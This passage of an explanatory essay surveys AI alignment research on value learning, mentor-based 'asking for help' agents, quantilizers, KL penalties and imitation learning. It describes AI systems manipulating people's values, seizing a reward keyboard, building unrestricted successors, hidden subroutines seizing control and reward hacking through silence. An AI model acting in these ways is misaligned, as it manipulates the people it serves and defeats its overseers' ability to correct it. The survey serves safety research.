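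A direct learner also needs an accurate account of how people's answers depend on their values, including after it has influenced those people. The designers have to supply this account because the learner never observes the correct reward and so can't check the account against the data. An agent that assumed people were always noisily rational would treat a yes as evidence of their values even after a one-sided campaign, and could unintentionally mislead itself. It might also dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative.

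### Learning what people would have said

Counterfactual learning avoids the need for such an account. The designers pick a default policy, and the agent pursues the reward function it would have learned by following that policy. Armstrong and colleagues imagine telling an AI to maximise whatever reward function an envelope will contain in an hour. The AI could write its own reward function and put it in the envelope. If the AI is instead told to maximise the reward function the envelope would have contained had nobody switched it on, it gains nothing by replacing the contents.

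In the simulation, the default policy was to walk to the mother. An agent that knew she would say "banker" went straight to the money and scored 9.9, and one that knew she would say "doctor" went straight to the stethoscope and scored 0.9.

This method assumes that the agent can predict what would have happened under the default policy, which requires people to respond in stable ways that the agent can learn. The choice of default also matters a lot. If the designers had chosen walking to the father as the default, the other career would have been correct whenever the parents disagreed. In the disease case, "what people would have said if nobody had switched the AI on" is not a useful default, because they might never have heard of the cure. A balanced public consultation would be better, but someone has to decide what counts as balanced.

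A counterfactual learner may also ignore a real correction that people wouldn't have made under the default policy. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so designers who want an uninfluenceable one must decide a great deal in advance. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* suggests a compromise in which the agent learns in an uninfluenceable way but plans as if nobody will ever change how it learns. The agent then has no reason to stop people from making such changes.

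### When there is no fixed fact to find

Both direct and counterfactual learning work best if people already have values for the AI to discover. *Our values are underdefined, changeable, and manipulable* cites an American survey from around 1950 in which 36% of people said they would let communist journalists report freely from the United States. The figure rose to 73% when people had already answered the same question about American journalists in the Soviet Union. Neither figure is obviously people's true view, and an AI that chose the order of the questions would also determine which result it got.

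In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue that asking people about their preferences is an intervention. People like a medical treatment better when told its survival rate than when told its death rate, even though the two contain the same information. An AI consulting the public about a cure would have to use one description or the other. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies the easier case of someone who has fixed tastes but is still discovering them, such as a viewer finding out which films they like.

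*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models AIs whose actions can change a person's reward function. In one example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. He scores the first at −100, but it turns him into a believer who scores each later one at 100. An AI that maximizes the total of the scores Bob gives at each step will convert him if it has at least three steps.

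Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for such an AI and find that each either encourages unwelcome influence or can make the AI too cautious to be useful. One objective, similar to counterfactual learning, judges every step by the values the person would have had if the AI had done nothing. For example, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate being one. Left alone, he would keep the ambition and never act on it, so the AI acts on that ambition by pushing him into poetry, which makes him miserable. Counterfactual learning can remove an AI's reason to choose which values it infers, but it doesn't stop the AI from changing people as it pursues those values.

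The most cautious of the eight allows a policy only if it is at least as good as doing nothing under every set of values the person might come to hold. If people might come to hold any of the health, choice and heredity views, the temporary treatment would pass this test and both versions of the permanent change would fail.

### Evidence that nobody can restore

An AI can also spoil its evidence without preferring any particular answer. Suppose it announces that people would probably endorse the permanent cure, before anyone has asked them. If people trust a superintelligence's judgment of what they want, their later answers may only repeat its estimate, even if it withdraws the announcement the next day. The announcement could therefore lose all 4 points that a reliable answer would have added. It would damage the means of correcting the AI while leaving the rest of the world unchanged.

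A direct learner with a good model of people would take this loss into account when deciding whether to speak, whereas a riggable learner would treat the extra agreement as a gain.

The temporary treatment has a similar problem. Patients who have lived without the disease for a month may judge a permanent cure differently afterwards. They may have learned something important about what they want, or come to depend on the programme. If everyone starts the treatment at once, the AI will have no untreated patients to compare them with. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes how a system's recommendations can contaminate its later training data, so that users become more alike and the system serves them less well.

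The AI could record people's views before it offered anything, let an independent body run the consultation, and start the programme later in some places than in others. Starting later would leave some patients ill for longer. The AI would have to arrange these measures before its first large action, because it could not collect people's earlier opinions afterwards.

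## Can an agent hand its dangerous decisions to a human?

Recording people's opinions before the first large action protects the evidence, but it doesn't tell an AI which large actions are safe. The AI could learn about many of them only by trying them, and some can't be undone. One proposal is to let a mentor choose the action whenever the AI doesn't know enough. The mentor is a human or some other policy that people already trust.

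### Heaven or Hell

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) calls the basic difficulty the "Heaven or Hell" problem. An agent has two actions. One leads to high reward forever, the other leads to low reward forever, and the agent can't tell which is which. If it avoids an untried action, it may miss the high reward forever, but if it tries the action, it may be stuck with the low one.

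*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives an exact version of the problem. In one environment, action *a* earns 1 point at every step, while action *b* leads to a state where every action earns 0 forever. A second environment is identical except that *a* and *b* are swapped. No learning rule does well in both, because the agent gets no evidence about which environment it is in until it has acted, and the wrong action can't be undone.

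In learning theory, a catastrophe is any error that the agent can't repair later, whatever its size. A robot car's crash is one, since the car can't make up for it by driving well afterwards. Most of the theory assumes that catastrophes don't happen. Some authors suppose that the agent can get back from any state, or that somebody resets it after each attempt. Others compare the agent only with what is still possible from its present position. Plaut and colleagues point out that an agent in Hell would count as a success by that standard, because all its remaining actions are equally bad.

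Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove a general result about the danger of exploration. They consider agents that are certain to act optimally in the long run, given the situation they are then in, in every environment a computer could simulate. Unless near-perfect rewards forever are available, any given event will either happen to such an agent or move permanently out of its reach. The agent therefore ends up either destroyed or too limited to destroy itself. This is because an agent that gave up on some course of action would be ignoring the possibility that one more try leads to such rewards.

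A mentor can supply the knowledge the agent can't safely get for itself. The mentor chooses the action in the agent's place, rather than judging its proposals as the human did in the off-switch game. Choosing is easier than judging in one respect. Cohen and colleagues argue that people may never carry out some dangerous sequence of actions because it is complicated and unfamiliar, even if they couldn't recognise the danger when somebody proposed it. In a simple environment with traps, their agent, which asks a mentor when it expects to learn a lot from the answer, did better than both its weak mentor and several agents that explored alone.

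The agent still has to decide when to ask. If it asks too rarely, it may end up in Hell, and if it asks all the time, people might as well do the work themselves.

### Planning for the worst of the likely worlds

The agent in Cohen and Hutter (2020), *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, has a list of world-models, each a complete account of how observations and rewards follow from its actions. It gives each one a probability and updates these as it learns. At every step it does the following:

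1. It takes the most probable world-models, in order, until together they hold more than a share β of its belief.
2. For each policy, it works out the expected reward in the worst of these worlds, and picks the policy for which this figure is highest.
3. It draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their probabilities, and calculates how well that mentor would do in that world. If the result beats its own worst-case figure by more than a random margin, it lets the real mentor choose. It also does so whenever its worst-case figure is zero.

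Suppose a medical AI is choosing between a new drug and an old one. It gives a 70% probability to a world where the new drug earns 0.9 and the old one 0.6, 25% to a world where the new drug earns 0 and the old one 0.6, and 5% to a world where both earn 0. If β is 0.65, the AI considers only the first world and prescribes the new drug. If β is 0.9, it considers the first two and prescribes the old drug, whose worst result is 0.6. If β is 0.97, it considers all three. Both drugs then have a worst case of 0, so it hands the decision to the mentor.

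With β at 0.9, the AI also sometimes asks. It may draw the first world together with a mentor who would prescribe the new drug, which gives a possible gain of 0.3. If the random margin is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2, the AI defers after 15% of such draws.

Cohen and Hutter prove three things about this agent, provided that the true world and the true mentor are on its lists and that the rewards it actually receives stay above some positive minimum:

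- In the long run, its policy is worth at least as much as the mentor's.
- The probability that it asks falls to zero.
- For any event that its world-models are rich enough to detect, designers can set β so high that the agent almost certainly never causes the event for the first time. Either the mentor causes it first, or it never happens.

The last guarantee holds even if the designers never thought of the event. For every such event, the list contains a "doomed" world that matches the real one until the event happens and gives zero reward from then on. Until then, both worlds predict the same observations, so no evidence can change the ratio between their probabilities, as with candidate values that fit all the data. If β is high enough, the doomed world always stays among those the agent considers, so any plan that would cause the event has a worst case of zero.

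The chance that this protection fails is at most

$$\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)}$$

where *w*(μ) is the prior probability of the true world and *c*ₑ is the doomed world's prior probability divided by the true one's. If each of these is one in a thousand, keeping the chance of failure below 1% takes a β of at least 0.99999999. A new agent that pessimistic would probably find a worst case of zero almost everywhere and ask constantly. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a long time first, so that the true world is already fairly probable when the agent takes over.

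Even an extremely pessimistic agent can improve on its mentor. In one example, the mentor picks heads or tails by flipping a fair coin, and heads gives twice as much reward as tails. Whatever the value of β, the agent eventually picks heads more than half the time.

The main drawback is that updating probabilities over so many possible worlds is computationally intractable, so the method is practical only if the list of worlds is very simple.

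### Ruling out worlds by watching the mentor

Kosoy's agent has only a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both how the world works and how the mentor behaves. The sets of states and actions are also finite, and the agent knows the reward for each state.

The mentor has to be "ε-sane", which means that they never take an action that does lasting damage to what the agent can achieve, and that in every state they have a more than ε chance of taking an action that is best in the long run. The mentor can therefore be quite unskilled, as long as they are safe and occasionally choose the best action.

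The agent draws a hypothesis at random according to its probability and follows the best policy for it for a fixed number of steps. It drops hypotheses once they become improbable enough. Before each action, it checks whether the mentor might take that action under every remaining hypothesis. If so, the agent goes ahead, because a sane mentor takes only safe actions and the action is therefore safe under all of them. Otherwise, the action might be a trap, so the agent lets the mentor act and watches.

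This solves the two-environment problem with a single handover. Suppose the agent draws the environment in which *a* is safe. In the other environment, *a* is the trap and a sane mentor would never take it, so the agent hands the decision to the mentor. The mentor takes *a*, which rules out the other environment, and the agent can act alone from then on.

Kosoy measures regret against the best possible policy rather than the mentor's. An agent with discount factor γ looks roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead. The bound on its total regret grows as the 3/4 power of that number, and the bound on handovers as the 1/4 power. Ignoring constants, an agent that looks 100 million steps ahead would hand over at most about 100 times and lose at most the equivalent of a million steps' reward, or 1%.

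The constants can be large, though. Both bounds grow at least as fast as the 1.5 power of the number of hypotheses, so having 100 times as many hypotheses makes the bounds at least 1,000 times weaker. A superintelligence acting in the real world would need a very large number of hypotheses.

### Asking when a situation is unfamiliar

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) does not use a list of possible worlds. Its agent faces a series of situations and in each one either acts or asks a mentor for help. Each action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, which the agent never observes. The agent aims to maximize the product of these chances, which is its overall chance of avoiding catastrophe. Its regret is the mentor's overall chance minus its own.

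Their first theorem shows that if the share of steps on which an agent asks its mentor for help shrinks towards zero, then in the worst case the agent will almost certainly cause a catastrophe eventually, even if the mentor never would. The proof represents situations as numbers between 0 and 1 and divides them into sections. In each section one of two actions is safe, and the agent can't use an answer about one section to work out which action is safe in another.

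Suppose, for example, that there are a million steps and 10,000 sections, and the agent asks 1,000 questions. It must guess in at least 9,000 sections, which leads to about 450,000 wrong actions. Even if each wrong action has, on average, only a one in 40,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe across all of them is only about one in 77,000.

The agent can do much better under two further assumptions. One is that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn from examples. "Operate if the tumour is wider than some fixed size" qualifies, at least if the cases don't arrive in the order that makes learning hardest. An arbitrary pattern of safe actions across ever more sections is too complex to qualify.

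The other assumption, local generalisation, is that the mentor's advice carries over between similar situations:

$$\big|\mu(s,\pi^m(s))-\mu(s,\pi^m(s'))\big|\;\le\;L\,\lVert s-s'\rVert$$

Here μ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe, π*ᵐ*(*s*) is what the mentor would do in situation *s*, and *L* is a constant. The left side is how much the chance changes if the agent, in situation *s*, does what the mentor would do in *s′* instead. This change is at most *L* times the distance between *s* and *s′*. For example, a 3 mm spot on an X-ray and a 3.1 mm one probably call for the same response. If the risk jumped at exactly 3 mm, a good description of the two situations would have to make the distance between them large.

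The agent asks the mentor some questions at random and uses the answers to predict what the mentor would do. It acts on a prediction only if the mentor chose the same action in a sufficiently similar earlier situation. Otherwise, it asks the mentor. The random questions limit how many mistakes the agent makes, and the similarity check limits how large each one can be. As the number of steps grows, both the agent's regret and the share of steps on which it asks approach zero.

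The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues adds ordinary rewards and a world that the agent's actions can permanently change. The mentor and the agent start from the same state and act separately, and regret is the difference between their total rewards. If the agent falls into Hell on its first step, the reward it loses on every later step adds to its regret. The proof splits regret into the loss from ending up in worse situations than the mentor would have reached and the loss from choosing worse actions in the situations the agent is in. An agent that can avoid catastrophe in general, with ever smaller regret, keeps both losses small.

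If it takes *n* numbers to describe a situation, then over *T* steps both the regret and the number of questions grow no faster than about

$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}$$

Ignoring constants and logarithms, this comes to about 32,000 questions over a million steps for *n* = 1 and 530,000 for *n* = 10. The agent would ask on fewer than one step in ten after 10,000 steps for *n* = 1, but only after 10²² steps for *n* = 10. It asks so often because it needs an example near every situation it might meet. Ten evenly spaced examples may cover a line, but covering ten dimensions equally well takes ten billion. Any useful description of a patient, let alone of a society, has far more than ten dimensions. Plaut and colleagues suggest that the agent could start with a stock of recorded examples, which might reduce the number of questions considerably.

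### An imagined loss

In Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, the real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes they could fall as low as −*L*, where *L* is large. After long experience of good rewards, it has little to gain from trying anything new and possibly a lot to lose. The agent maximises expected reward, and its mistaken belief about the possible losses makes it cautious without a special rule for worst cases.

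A mentor takes over whenever the agent's expected average reward from then on is −1 or less. If the probability that a permanent loss has begun is *p*, its expected average reward is at most 1 − (*L* + 1)*p*. The agent therefore hands over once *p* reaches 2/(*L* + 1), which is 2% when *L* is 99 and two in a million when *L* is 999,999.

The safety theorem covers any event that a computer program can recognise. If the shortest such program is *K* bits long, the agent never causes the event before a mentor does, provided that

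$$L\;\ge\;2^{K+C}$$

where *C* is a fixed constant. The agent's beliefs include worlds that carry on normally until the event occurs and pay −*L* from then on, and worlds with shorter descriptions get higher probabilities. Each extra bit in the description doubles the *L* that designers need. An event like "the reactor's temperature passes 1,000 degrees" might take few bits to describe, but "people suffer a wrong that they would never have agreed to" could take an enormous number.

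A larger *L* also helps after a mentor has set a precedent. If *L* is 1,000 times the minimum for some event, mentors must have caused the event 36 times before the agent can cause it.

The agent also hands over to a mentor at random, with probability *t*^(−1/3) at step *t*, to learn what its mentors can do. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that, for any ε > 0, the agent's prospects fall noticeably short of the best mentor's on no more than about *T*^(2/3+ε) of the first *T* steps. Ignoring constants, that is roughly 10,000 steps in a million. Both this result and Cohen and Hutter's performance result compare the agent with a mentor starting from the agent's current position, so neither counts the loss from an earlier fall into Hell. For both designs, the assurance against such a fall comes from the safety theorems.

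The agent also becomes independent slowly. The random handovers get longer over time, and under the published schedule, an agent with a discount factor of 0.99 would still be following mentors about 70% of the time around its millionth step and about 4% of the time around its trillionth.

### How the designs compare

| Design | What it assumes | What it guarantees | Can a computer run it? |
|---|---|---|---|
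| Planning for the worst likely world | The true world and mentor are on the agent's lists | At least the mentor's prospects in the long run; almost certainly never the first to cause a given event | Only with a very simple list of worlds |
| Delegative reinforcement learning | Finitely many states, actions and hypotheses; known rewards; a mentor who avoids traps and sometimes acts optimally | Nearly the best possible reward, with few handovers | Yes, for small problems |
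| Asking in unfamiliar situations | A learnable mentor policy; local generalisation; a perfect measure of similarity | Nearly the mentor's total reward, counting irreversible errors | In principle, but too slowly for practical use |
| Golden Handcuffs | Safe mentors; a world that a computer could simulate; a large enough *L* | The best mentor's prospects at nearly every step; never the first to cause a simple event | No, though approximations may be possible |

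The designs with the widest scope are the hardest to compute, and the design that needs the fewest questions assumes the most prior knowledge. None of them is ready to control a powerful AI. They do show that an agent can learn to act well without trying everything, if it has the right kind of mentor.

### The mentor's job

That mentor has to be extremely safe. Suppose a mentor has one chance in a thousand of causing a catastrophe with each decision. Over 10,000 decisions, the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe is less than one in 20,000, so a theorem that the agent will do nearly as well as the mentor gives very little assurance of safety. Plaut, Zhu and Russell say that if no reliably safe mentor exists for some use of AI, it may be better to avoid that use.

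The mentor must also be available whenever the agent asks. The theorems cover the number of questions but not the time it takes to answer them. An AI that took a thousand steps a second would finish a million steps in 17 minutes, and even in the one-dimensional case a human would face 32,000 questions in that time.

A subtler problem is that the mentor may face situations that no human would have got into. People avoid many dangers because they would never think of the complicated actions that lead to them. If a surgeon takes over halfway through an operation that only an AI could have begun, this protection is lost, and there may be no safe action left. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that each mentor inherits the results of other policies' earlier actions. They also warn that the agent might build a successor without the handcuffs, and that a mentor who took over from the original agent might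 be unable to stop it.

All the designs except Kosoy's treat some form of novelty as a sign of danger, but new things can be good. The first permanent cure for a disease is unprecedented, and an agent that left all unprecedented events to its mentors could never be the first to produce one. Ebtekar and Cohen concede that their agent can't achieve anything that requires superhuman ability its mentors lack. A superintelligence that followed this rule would lose much of what makes it worth building. These designs can also miss familiar harms. If doctors have often treated patients without proper consent, the agent has many precedents for doing the same and may not treat it as dangerous.

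The agent in the 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues has to measure perfectly how similar two situations are. Recognising unfamiliar inputs is still a major open problem in machine learning, and an agent that mistakes a new situation for a familiar one won't ask a human for help.

### When the values are uncertain too

These theorems are mostly about agents that don't know how the world works. The permanent cure poses a different kind of Heaven or Hell problem for an AI that is unsure of human values, because whether the cure leads to Heaven or Hell depends on whether people would endorse it on reflection.

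Kosoy's 2019 theorem doesn't cover an agent that is still learning human values, since its agent knows the reward function. In an earlier design, *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the agent started out ignorant of both the environment and the rewards, but its mentor knew both. According to *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, that mentor had to be more likely to choose the optimal action than any other. Once the agent could observe its rewards, the mentor only had to avoid traps and occasionally be right. So when the agent doesn't know the values, the mentor has to be good at the task as well as safe.

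Cohen and Hutter's agent can be uncertain about what its rewards mean. In their example, an operator types in the agent's rewards at a keyboard. In one world-model, the reward is whatever number somebody enters, so the best plan is to seize the keyboard. In another, the reward is how satisfied the operators are. An ordinary agent might seize the keyboard to find out which model is true. A sufficiently pessimistic agent would leave it alone, because seizing it would bring little reward in the second model. This amounts to applying maximin to candidate values. Cohen and Hutter offer it only as an informal argument and say they haven't settled the matter.

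The 2025 result of Plaut and colleagues goes furthest, because their agent never observes rewards. Its behaviour is therefore the same whatever the true reward function is, and the bound on its regret holds for every reward function at once. Suppose we could score each step between 0 and 1 on the health view, the choice view and the heredity view. Given enough steps, the agent would do nearly as well as its mentor on all three, and nobody would have to decide which view was right or how to compare their units.

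It does this by learning what the mentor would do, which is close to copying the mentor throughout. The agent can't discover that the mentor is wrong about what people want. If the mentor would give everyone the permanent cure, the agent would too, and its regret would be close to zero even if people came to see the cure as a terrible wrong.

The proof also assumes that the mentor's policy is fixed from the start. But the agent's own actions might change the mentor's opinions, or people might change their minds about heritable treatments years after the agent had almost stopped asking. The agent would notice such a change only if its description of each situation included people's current opinions, so that a shift in opinion would make a familiar decision look unfamiliar again.

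## Is imitating people a safe fallback?

An AI that isn't sure what people value could do what a person would do in its place, and depart from that only with good reason. It wouldn't need a finished utility function. To copy a doctor who warns patients about a risky operation, the AI has to predict the warning, but it doesn't have to know how the doctor weighs consent against health. It also doesn't have to choose between candidate values that explain the doctor's conduct equally well, because they all predict the same warning.

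The AI also copies some of the person's caution. Arbital's essay on the delivery robot points out that an agent that mimics its user can still take the value of information into account, because the user would. If a careful official would consult the public before releasing a permanent cure, an AI that copies the official will do so too.

### Acting only where models of the human agree

The AI first has to learn what the person would do, and its early guesses may be wrong. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, describe an imitator that acts for itself only as far as its best models of the human agree. Each model gives a probability for every action in every situation, and the imitator updates its confidence in the models as it watches the human. At each step it does the following:

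1. It keeps the most probable models. A setting α determines how improbable a model must be before the imitator ignores it.
2. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any of these models gives, and takes the action with that probability.
3. With whatever probability is left over, it asks the human to choose.

Suppose two models of the official remain. One gives a 90% chance of offering the temporary treatment and a 10% chance of releasing the permanent cure. The other gives a 70% chance of the treatment and a 30% chance of a public consultation. The imitator offers the treatment with probability 70% and asks the official the other 30% of the time. It never releases the cure on its own, because the second model gives that action zero probability.

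Cohen and his co-authors tried this in a simulated travel agency whose three clients would quit if their restaurant recommendations clearly stopped matching their tastes. The imitator had about half a million models of the employee it was copying. Across 20 runs of roughly 12,000 recommendations each, it asked the employee an average of about 487 times per run, and no client ever quit.

The chance that the imitator ever drops the true model of the human is at most α divided by that model's prior probability. While it keeps the true model, it is no more likely to take any given action on its own than the human is to take that action, so it doesn't do anything the human would never do.

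The guarantee is weaker for events that the human would cause only rarely. The human may also choose the action when asked, so its total probability at any step can reach twice the human's own, and the excess can build up over time. If the human would cause some event within *t* steps with probability *p*, the imitator's probability of causing it while it keeps the true model is at most roughly

$$\frac{t^{2}s}{\big(\ln\frac{t^{2}s}{27\,p}\big)^{3}},\qquad s=\frac{|A|}{\alpha^{3}}\Big(\frac{24}{w}+12\Big)$$

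where |*A*| is the number of actions and *w* is the true model's prior probability. This bound shrinks to zero as *p* does, but extremely slowly. With two actions, 100 steps, a *w* of 0.5 and an α of 0.005, it stays above 1, and so rules nothing out, until *p* is below about 10⁻⁹²⁰⁰. For such a short run, the doubling at each step gives a better limit of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, times the human's probability.

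The theorem also assumes that one of the models describes the human correctly and that the world responds the same way no matter who acts. But people might react differently to a cure announced by a superintelligence than to one announced by a health minister.

### Choosing among the better human-like actions

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer (2016) is a way to do better than the human while keeping some of the protection. It ranks the actions a human might take by how good they look under the AI's provisional values, then picks at random from the top fraction *q*. Within that fraction, actions keep the relative frequencies they have among humans. If *D*(*a*) is the probability that a human would take action *a*, the quantilizer's probability *Q*(*a*) satisfies

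$$Q(a)\le\frac{D(a)}{q}$$

With *q* = 0.01, no action becomes more than 100 times as likely as it is for a human, so the expected harm is at most 100 times the human's. A one-in-a-million chance of disaster becomes at most one in 10,000. This limit holds even if nobody knows which actions are harmful. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary by the research institute where Taylor worked, no other strategy that limits the expected harm in this way does better.

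The harm can reach that limit, though. Suppose one official in 100 would give everyone the permanent cure without asking, and the AI's provisional values rank this above everything else that officials might do. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 would do it 10% of the time, and one with *q* = 0.01 would do it every time. *Embedded Agency* (2019) says that lowering *q* can seem to improve performance until the system fails, possibly without warning.

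The limit also applies only to each choice separately. If the AI quantilizes six decisions in sequence with *q* = 0.1, it can be up to a million times as likely as a human to take a particular series of six actions. Quantilizing whole plans keeps the factor to at most 10, but requires knowing how likely a human would be to follow each complete plan.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, shows that the guarantee depends on how the AI's scores can be wrong. Quantilizing gives the best guarantee if the scores can overrate actions by any amount but underrate them only by a limited amount. If only overrating is limited, either plain imitation or plain maximising has a better guarantee. If neither is limited, only plain imitation has any guarantee.

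Carey also tested quantilizers on three games with misleading scores. In one, a simulated robot was supposed to hop forward, but its score measured how far it leaned forward, so an agent that maximised the score fell over. Quantilizers outperformed maximisers in all three games. They clearly outperformed imitation only in the hopping game, with *q* = 0.01, and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. One of those two, a pinball game, was the only game the quantilizer's guarantee covered.

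Engineers already use a close relative of the quantilizer called best-of-*N*, in which a model produces *N* answers and a scoring program picks the one with the highest score. This makes any answer at most *N* times as likely as it would be from the model alone, but the chosen answer may be the one whose score is most inflated. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tests robots with a softer rule that picks randomly among 75 candidate actions, with better odds for those that score higher. Without selection, the robots completed 43.8% of tasks safely. The better settings of the softer rule added 8 or 9 percentage points, but no setting was best for every kind of scoring error. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) instead proposes lowering the scores of unusual answers, because the scoring program is least reliable on them.

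A quantilizing AI might also build a successor that doesn't quantilize. *Embedded Agency* sees no special reason for the AI to pass the rule on. MIRI's 2015 summary considered the risk that an agent that needs only good-enough results would build a maximiser to get them. It suggested that a quantilizer could avoid this if handing decisions to a maximiser counted as bizarre by human standards. But people often build maximising software, so handing decisions to a maximiser may not count as bizarre enough.

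### Penalties for straying from human behaviour

Developers of language models often start with a base model that has learned to predict human text. They then train it to earn rewards, with a penalty for moving away from the base model. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\beta)=\sum_{a}\pi(a)\,\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\beta(a)}$$

Here π is the agent's policy, β is the base policy, and distance is measured in nats. An agent that always does something the base policy does one time in 100 is 4.6 nats away, which is also the maximum distance of a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01. If the base policy does it only one time in about 22,000, the agent is 10 nats away. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that a version of best-of-*N* with a random number of answers comes close to the best possible trade-off between reward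 and this distance.

Because β is only a learned imitation, the penalty can be finite for something the human would never do. It would be infinite if β were the human's own policy. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that an agent can therefore be close to the imitation but very far from the human. Suppose the official would never release the permanent cure, but the imitation hasn't seen enough to rule it out and gives it a one-in-a-million chance. An agent that always releases the cure is 13.8 nats from the imitation, even though it is infinitely far from the official's own policy.

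Collecting more examples doesn't reliably solve this. Cohen and colleagues consider an ideal learner that gives some weight to every computable account of the human, and more weight to shorter ones. For any account that fits the data, there is a slightly longer one in which the human behaves the same way until event E happens, then maximises the AI's reward. If E has never happened, both accounts fit the data equally well. If the addition takes 20 bits to write, the learner gives the longer account about a millionth of the weight it gives the original. The agent can wait for E, use about 14 nats of its allowance to switch to the behaviour in the longer account, and then maximise its reward with no further penalty.

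The same argument supports the safety of Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent, but here it leads to the opposite result. The pessimistic agent avoided any event that might be the start of a doomed world, while an agent that maximises reward can take advantage of the same kind of event.

More data rules out switches at events that have already happened, but simple new events keep occurring. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, whose makers have trouble with new road conditions even with enormous datasets.

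In one experiment, a language model, Mixtral, played both a teacher and a student. The teacher was trained to make the student's replies sound positive, with a total allowance of 10 or 20 nats per conversation. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half marks, so the teacher learned to say nothing. With 20 nats, it also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more replies. It used most of its allowance early on, and once both sides had fallen silent, staying silent used very little more.

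Another language model judged the original teacher better than the 20-nat teacher in 89% of comparisons, and better than the 10-nat teacher in 85%. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations in the training data has a teacher who keeps answering with silence, so the 10-nat agent probably differed more from people than from the base model. When conversations were longer but the total allowance stayed the same, silence was no less frequent, and with 20 nats it was more frequent. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to watch the total distance over a conversation rather than the distance per word.

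The harm in this experiment was only rudeness, and the model was weak by current standards. The experiment also did not test part of the theory, because silence is simple for reasons unrelated to earning the most reward. But the system did use a small allowance to lock in behaviour that people would hardly ever show.

### The proposed repair

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the principle "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do". Instead, they would measure the agent's distance from the agreement-based imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the human gives it. If one of those models is true, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the human does, so the agent is at least as far from the imitator as from the human. An agent within 10 nats of the imitator is therefore within 10 nats of the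 human.

The plausible models may disagree so much that the agent can take no action within its allowance and has to stop or ask for help. A bigger problem is that nobody knows how to compute this imitator for a realistic problem. Several separately trained models could stand in for the full set, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on them where a catastrophe is possible, because all the models might miss the same possibility. They also expect the method to allow "decently-superhuman" performance at best.

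### Powers that no person has held

Plain imitation, with no reward to maximise, may be much safer. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue that an advanced imitator would probably not cause human extinction. An AI that took over and let everyone die would be imitating people very badly, because no person has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept extinction if they did.

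One argument Cohen and Hutter answer is that the imitator might contain a subroutine with goals of its own, which copies people faithfully during training and seizes control later. They reply that such a subroutine would do nothing useful in training except approve the output of the part that does the copying, so training would tend to replace it with something that did more to improve the copy. They admit that this reply isn't conclusive.

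Their confidence in imitators does not conflict with the failure of distance penalties. An imitator that gives a disastrous plan a one-in-a-million chance will almost never carry it out, but a reward maximiser that starts from the same imitator may search for that plan and choose it every time.

Imitation is a less clear guide for an AI with powers that nobody has held. People have never been able to seize total control, so their restraint is little evidence of what they would do if they could. Copying people would not by itself give an AI such powers. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) says there is no reason to expect a purely imitative system to become more capable than the people it copies. But if designers added other abilities, or ran a huge number of copies very fast, the AI would face choices that no human has faced. For example, no official has ever had a heritable cure ready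 to release to the whole world. A cautious imitator would ask an official what to do, but the official would have no experience of such a choice either.

### Copied mistakes and multiplied harm

An imitator copies people's mistakes along with their good sense, and adds its own. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda cite an earlier result that an imitator that errs with probability ε in situations the human would reach may make as many as *T*²ε errors over *T* steps. An error rate of 1 in 1,000 could then lead to 10 errors in 100 steps, instead of the 0.1 one might expect. This is because one mistake may put the imitator in a situation the human would never have reached, where it has no examples to follow and is more likely to err again. A better training method can reduce the total to about *T*ε, but only if the imitator can roughly recover from its mistakes, which an irreversible action may prevent.

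Even a perfect copy of a person can be too dangerous at a large scale. A surgeon who makes 10,000 serious decisions in a career, each with a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, has about a 1% chance of ever causing one. An AI that copied the surgeon exactly and made a billion such decisions would cause about 1,000 disasters, and a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 could cause up to 100,000. The copies would also share the surgeon's blind spots, whereas different surgeons can notice each other's mistakes.

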